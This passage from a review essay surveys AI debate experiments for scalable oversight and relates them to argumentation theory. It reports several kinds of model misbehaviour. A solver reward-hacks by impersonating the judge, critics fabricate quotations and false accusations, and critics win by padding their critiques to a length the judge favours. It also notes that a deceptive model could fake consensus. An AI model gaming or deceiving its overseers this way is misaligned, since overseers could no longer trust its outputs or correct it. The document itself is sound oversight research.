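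A few people now work in both fields. Esin Durmus moved from argumentation research to Anthropic, though to study persuasion rather than training by debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports debate experiments done under the guidance of Gerardo Simari and Maria Vanina Martinez, who have both worked on formal argumentation. Its review of related work covers alignment research on debate but not dialogue games.

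The experiments did include something close to a commitment rule, since each debater had to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its general position. Carro and colleagues added this because the models, which their developers had trained to be truthful, might otherwise have come to agree, which would have been a successful ending in Walton and Krabbe's game.

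## What have experiments with debate shown about weak judges?

Researchers usually test debate by giving a weaker judge questions with known answers and counting how often the judge gets them right. The standard comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. In some versions, the researchers assign the consultant its answer. If half of the assigned answers are wrong, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer. This is a harder baseline to beat, since a capable consultant is often right, and it is closer to how people use AI advisers.

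### Who can read the text

Early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns, but this did not make the judges significantly more accurate. Results improved when only the debaters could read the passage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that Julian Michael and colleagues found a benefit in 2023 with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive.

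A debater who can read a hidden passage can quote from it, which gives the judge new information as well as arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the benefit may therefore come from finding evidence rather than from better checking. For example, a city official who has never seen the lottery study would learn something from quotations. Scalable oversight is mainly about situations where the official has the whole study but can't follow the statistics, and so needs a different kind of help.

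In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on subjects including mathematics, programming and logic, with no information hidden from the judges. Judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the questions themselves. Debate could make them less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters or the same model as them.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

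Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that has access to all the information. In their experiment, a model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. After each gave two speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the first model defended its answer unopposed.

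The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro F1, in points out of 100. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
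| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a model for wrong answers reinforces bad reasoning.

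Debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone. In the last two pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

A stronger judge also gained less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the score in debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points. On this task, adding a critic raised the small judge's score slightly above what the large judge scored without one.

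Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. One independent critique may be enough for someone who only wants a verdict on a finished answer.

### Checking a critic or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues also argue that debate works only if the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. The gpt-oss judge checked far less once a critic had spoken, and it summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were witness testimony.

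The evidence for this second condition is weaker. In the three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic, so a judge who always copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well. In the other two pairings, copying the critic would have made little difference either way. There were only five pairings, and both conditions held or failed together in each, so the experiment can't show whether checking mattered. Checking would matter a great deal if the critic were sometimes dishonest, but nobody had trained these critics to win.

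Walton's critical questions address this problem of relying on an expert's word. Elasky and colleagues cite no argumentation research and did not use them. Just adding the questions to the judge's instructions might not have helped much, because the instructions already told judges on the programming task to work through an example, and the gpt-oss judge usually failed to do so after hearing a critic.

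Walton's question about backup evidence could have improved the experiment. The researchers could have had some critics name an input on which the program fails and others say only that the program was wrong. By also planting false criticisms and seeing which judges noticed, they could have measured how well judges check criticisms separately from how accurate the critics are.

Legal researchers have designed a related test that does draw on argument mining (Suttle and Lillis, 2026, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*). They took 15 cases on which senior judges had disagreed and gave language models acting as judges arguments from stronger and weaker advocates. If a model's verdict changes with the quality of the advocate, the model may be too easy to persuade. Researchers can measure this even when nobody knows the right answer, as with many questions that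 AI supervisors will face.

### Training with a critic

The 2018 proposal was to train models on judges' verdicts, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. Their baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge replaces human raters. One model wrote a solution, and a weaker model that stayed fixed during training judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the first model also acted as a critic, commenting on each solution before the judge gave its verdict.

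The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were in favour, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they replaced the judge's votes with those answers.

At its best, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6% of new problems, the one trained by debate solved 74.7%, and the one trained on the right answers solved 77.3%. Debate therefore closed this share of the gap:

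(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a small gain. The more important result is that, without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The model had learned to add comments to its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

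With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

Some of this stability may have come from slower learning, which could itself delay reward hacking. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. However, preliminary runs in which the critic did not learn were no better than the baseline, which suggests that training the critic alongside the solver did matter. The 45% figure rests on a single run with the right answers.

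Kenton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, having the judge choose the better of two solutions. But the model learned to exploit this judge even faster than the one that assessed a single solution.

### What the critics learned

One set of instructions told the critic to be an honest assistant, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, critics with these instructions often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did, because their reward depended on the judge rejecting it. They pointed out steps that really were missing, but also quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

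The debaters behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

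This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that later speeches add nothing. However, their critics had not learned to bluff, and a reply is probably more useful when there are false accusations to answer. With the normal judge, Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from replies.

In another 2026 study, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. By Kenton and colleagues' account, the solver became more accurate, but critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this small room for improvement is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Both studies show that training can improve the answers without making the critics honest.

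Critics may also find it hard to win by being truthful. Kenton and colleagues rewarded some critics for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. These critics improved only slowly, while others that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well. So the model could learn to recognise the truth much more easily than to convince the judge of it.

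### Winning by length

In Kenton and colleagues' first trials, critics could write as much as they liked. They began writing much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. This stopped critics from dominating, although at 150 words they turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes still won too often.

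Potash and colleagues had measured much the same bias in people in 2017. Kenton and colleagues, at DeepMind, cite neither that paper nor any other argumentation research on length. They do cite a 2023 study of language models as judges, which had identified the same bias, as Elasky and colleagues note. Kenton and colleagues therefore rediscovered the length effect, but they already had a source for it that was closer to their own work than the argumentation research.

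If the team had known the 2017 result, they might have set word limits from the start, but the final design would probably have been the same. A method from the older work would have been more useful. Kenton and colleagues could have cut the long critiques to 100 words, much as Tan and colleagues trimmed replies from ChangeMyView, and shown the judge the shortened versions to see how many verdicts changed.

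That would have measured how much critics gained from the extra words, but not whether judges should have been persuaded by them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a length limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

### What judges believe beforehand

People rarely have strong opinions about mathematics problems, but they often come to a factual dispute with a view already. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct such views. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

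Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed the other way. Most of the improvement came from people whose general belief was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

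In consultancy, where an adviser argues unopposed, accuracy among 80 people went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after a debate.

These results are encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, the true figure could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

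Combining people's verdicts improved accuracy. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote, which was correct 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Results for model judges varied much more. The table shows accuracy when the researchers gave the judge no belief to adopt.

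| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0%, not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0%, not significant |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from debate. Gemma, a much smaller model, may have been too weak to evaluate Claude's arguments.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to adopt a true or false belief about the topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after a debate (from 13% to 8%), whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate (from 4% to 20%). The models had instructions to stay in character but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so the results may reflect how each model balanced those instructions more than how it would revise a belief of its own.

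Rahman and colleagues had done a similar study in 2025, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They compared judges who held mainstream views with sceptical ones, and used both people and models. Carro and colleagues report that their human judges improved more than Rahman's, but started from lower accuracy. The choice of topics may partly explain the difference, since people are likely to have firmer views on COVID-19 than on supersonic aircraft. In Rahman's study, models that had adopted a persona were more accurate than both people and models without one, while Carro and colleagues' models with assigned beliefs ended up close to human accuracy.

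Argumentation researchers had shown by 2018 that an audience's existing views strongly affect which arguments it finds convincing. For this point, Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper cites psychology research, including a classic 1979 experiment on biased reading of evidence, but not the argumentation studies by Lukin and colleagues or Durmus and Cardie. The omission probably didn't affect the design, because Carro and colleagues measured beliefs and confidence before the debate. They also knew the older work, because they had cited Durmus and Cardie a year earlier.

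### Debaters with opinions of their own

That earlier paper was about the debaters' beliefs. A debater that believes a false answer is not lying, so it may argue as well as an honest opponent who is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore asked four language models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently, and had the models argue both for and against their opinions.

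All four models won more often when they argued for their own opinions. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being shown the models' opinions, it rated the ones models had made against their own opinions as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people.

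A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' opinions, so they would win more often when defending those opinions, even with worse arguments. The judge chose the same side of a question 78–86% of the time, whoever was debating. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that lying is harder than telling the truth.

Carro and colleagues suspected that the judge had opinions, and they cited Durmus and Cardie on this point when explaining why they added the separate comparison of arguments. An older finding about audiences thus led alignment researchers to add a measurement. However, GPT-5 may have had opinions too, so the second comparison did not fully remove the problem.

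The study also found that when debaters took turns, model judges favoured whoever spoke second, which is consistent with Dung's old saying about the last word. The second speaker can answer an argument that the judge has just read, and nobody answers the second speaker's last one. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in their 2026 experiment.

### Letting the experts agree

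Debate makes each side keep defending its answer even after it has seen that the other side is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried letting the two sides agree in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They chose 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In each of up to five turns, the models looked for the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depended. Each model then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weak judge read the exchange and gave the final answer.

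| What the judge received | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, then accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Its accuracy was therefore roughly

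share of questions on which the models agreed on the right answer + q × share on which they still disagreed

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side. With so few disagreements left, q hardly matters. In effect, the judge had stopped judging.

Collaboration between models is fine if they are honest and usually persuade each other of the truth. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer, and judges were right only about 38% of the time, compared with about 57% when they heard from two independent consultants. Across all the questions, the better model in each pair was initially right 64.6% of the time, so someone who knew which model was better could have done slightly better by using its initial answer and skipping the discussion. A stronger judge, GPT-4, did better with debate than with collaboration, perhaps because it could learn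 from an unresolved disagreement.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Modgil's proposal for joint reasoning depends on a similar assumption. A deceptive model could mislead the judge by persuading the other model, because the judge would then see a consensus.

The paper cites a 2006 article on argumentation theory in passing, but its main ideas come from mediation and from a technique for resolving disagreements that a member of the LessWrong forum described in 2016. Its method closely resembles Walton and Krabbe's persuasion dialogue. If it had also kept a record of each model's commitments, as persuasion dialogues do, the judge could have seen which statement a model gave up before changing its answer, and checked that statement instead of accepting the whole agreement.
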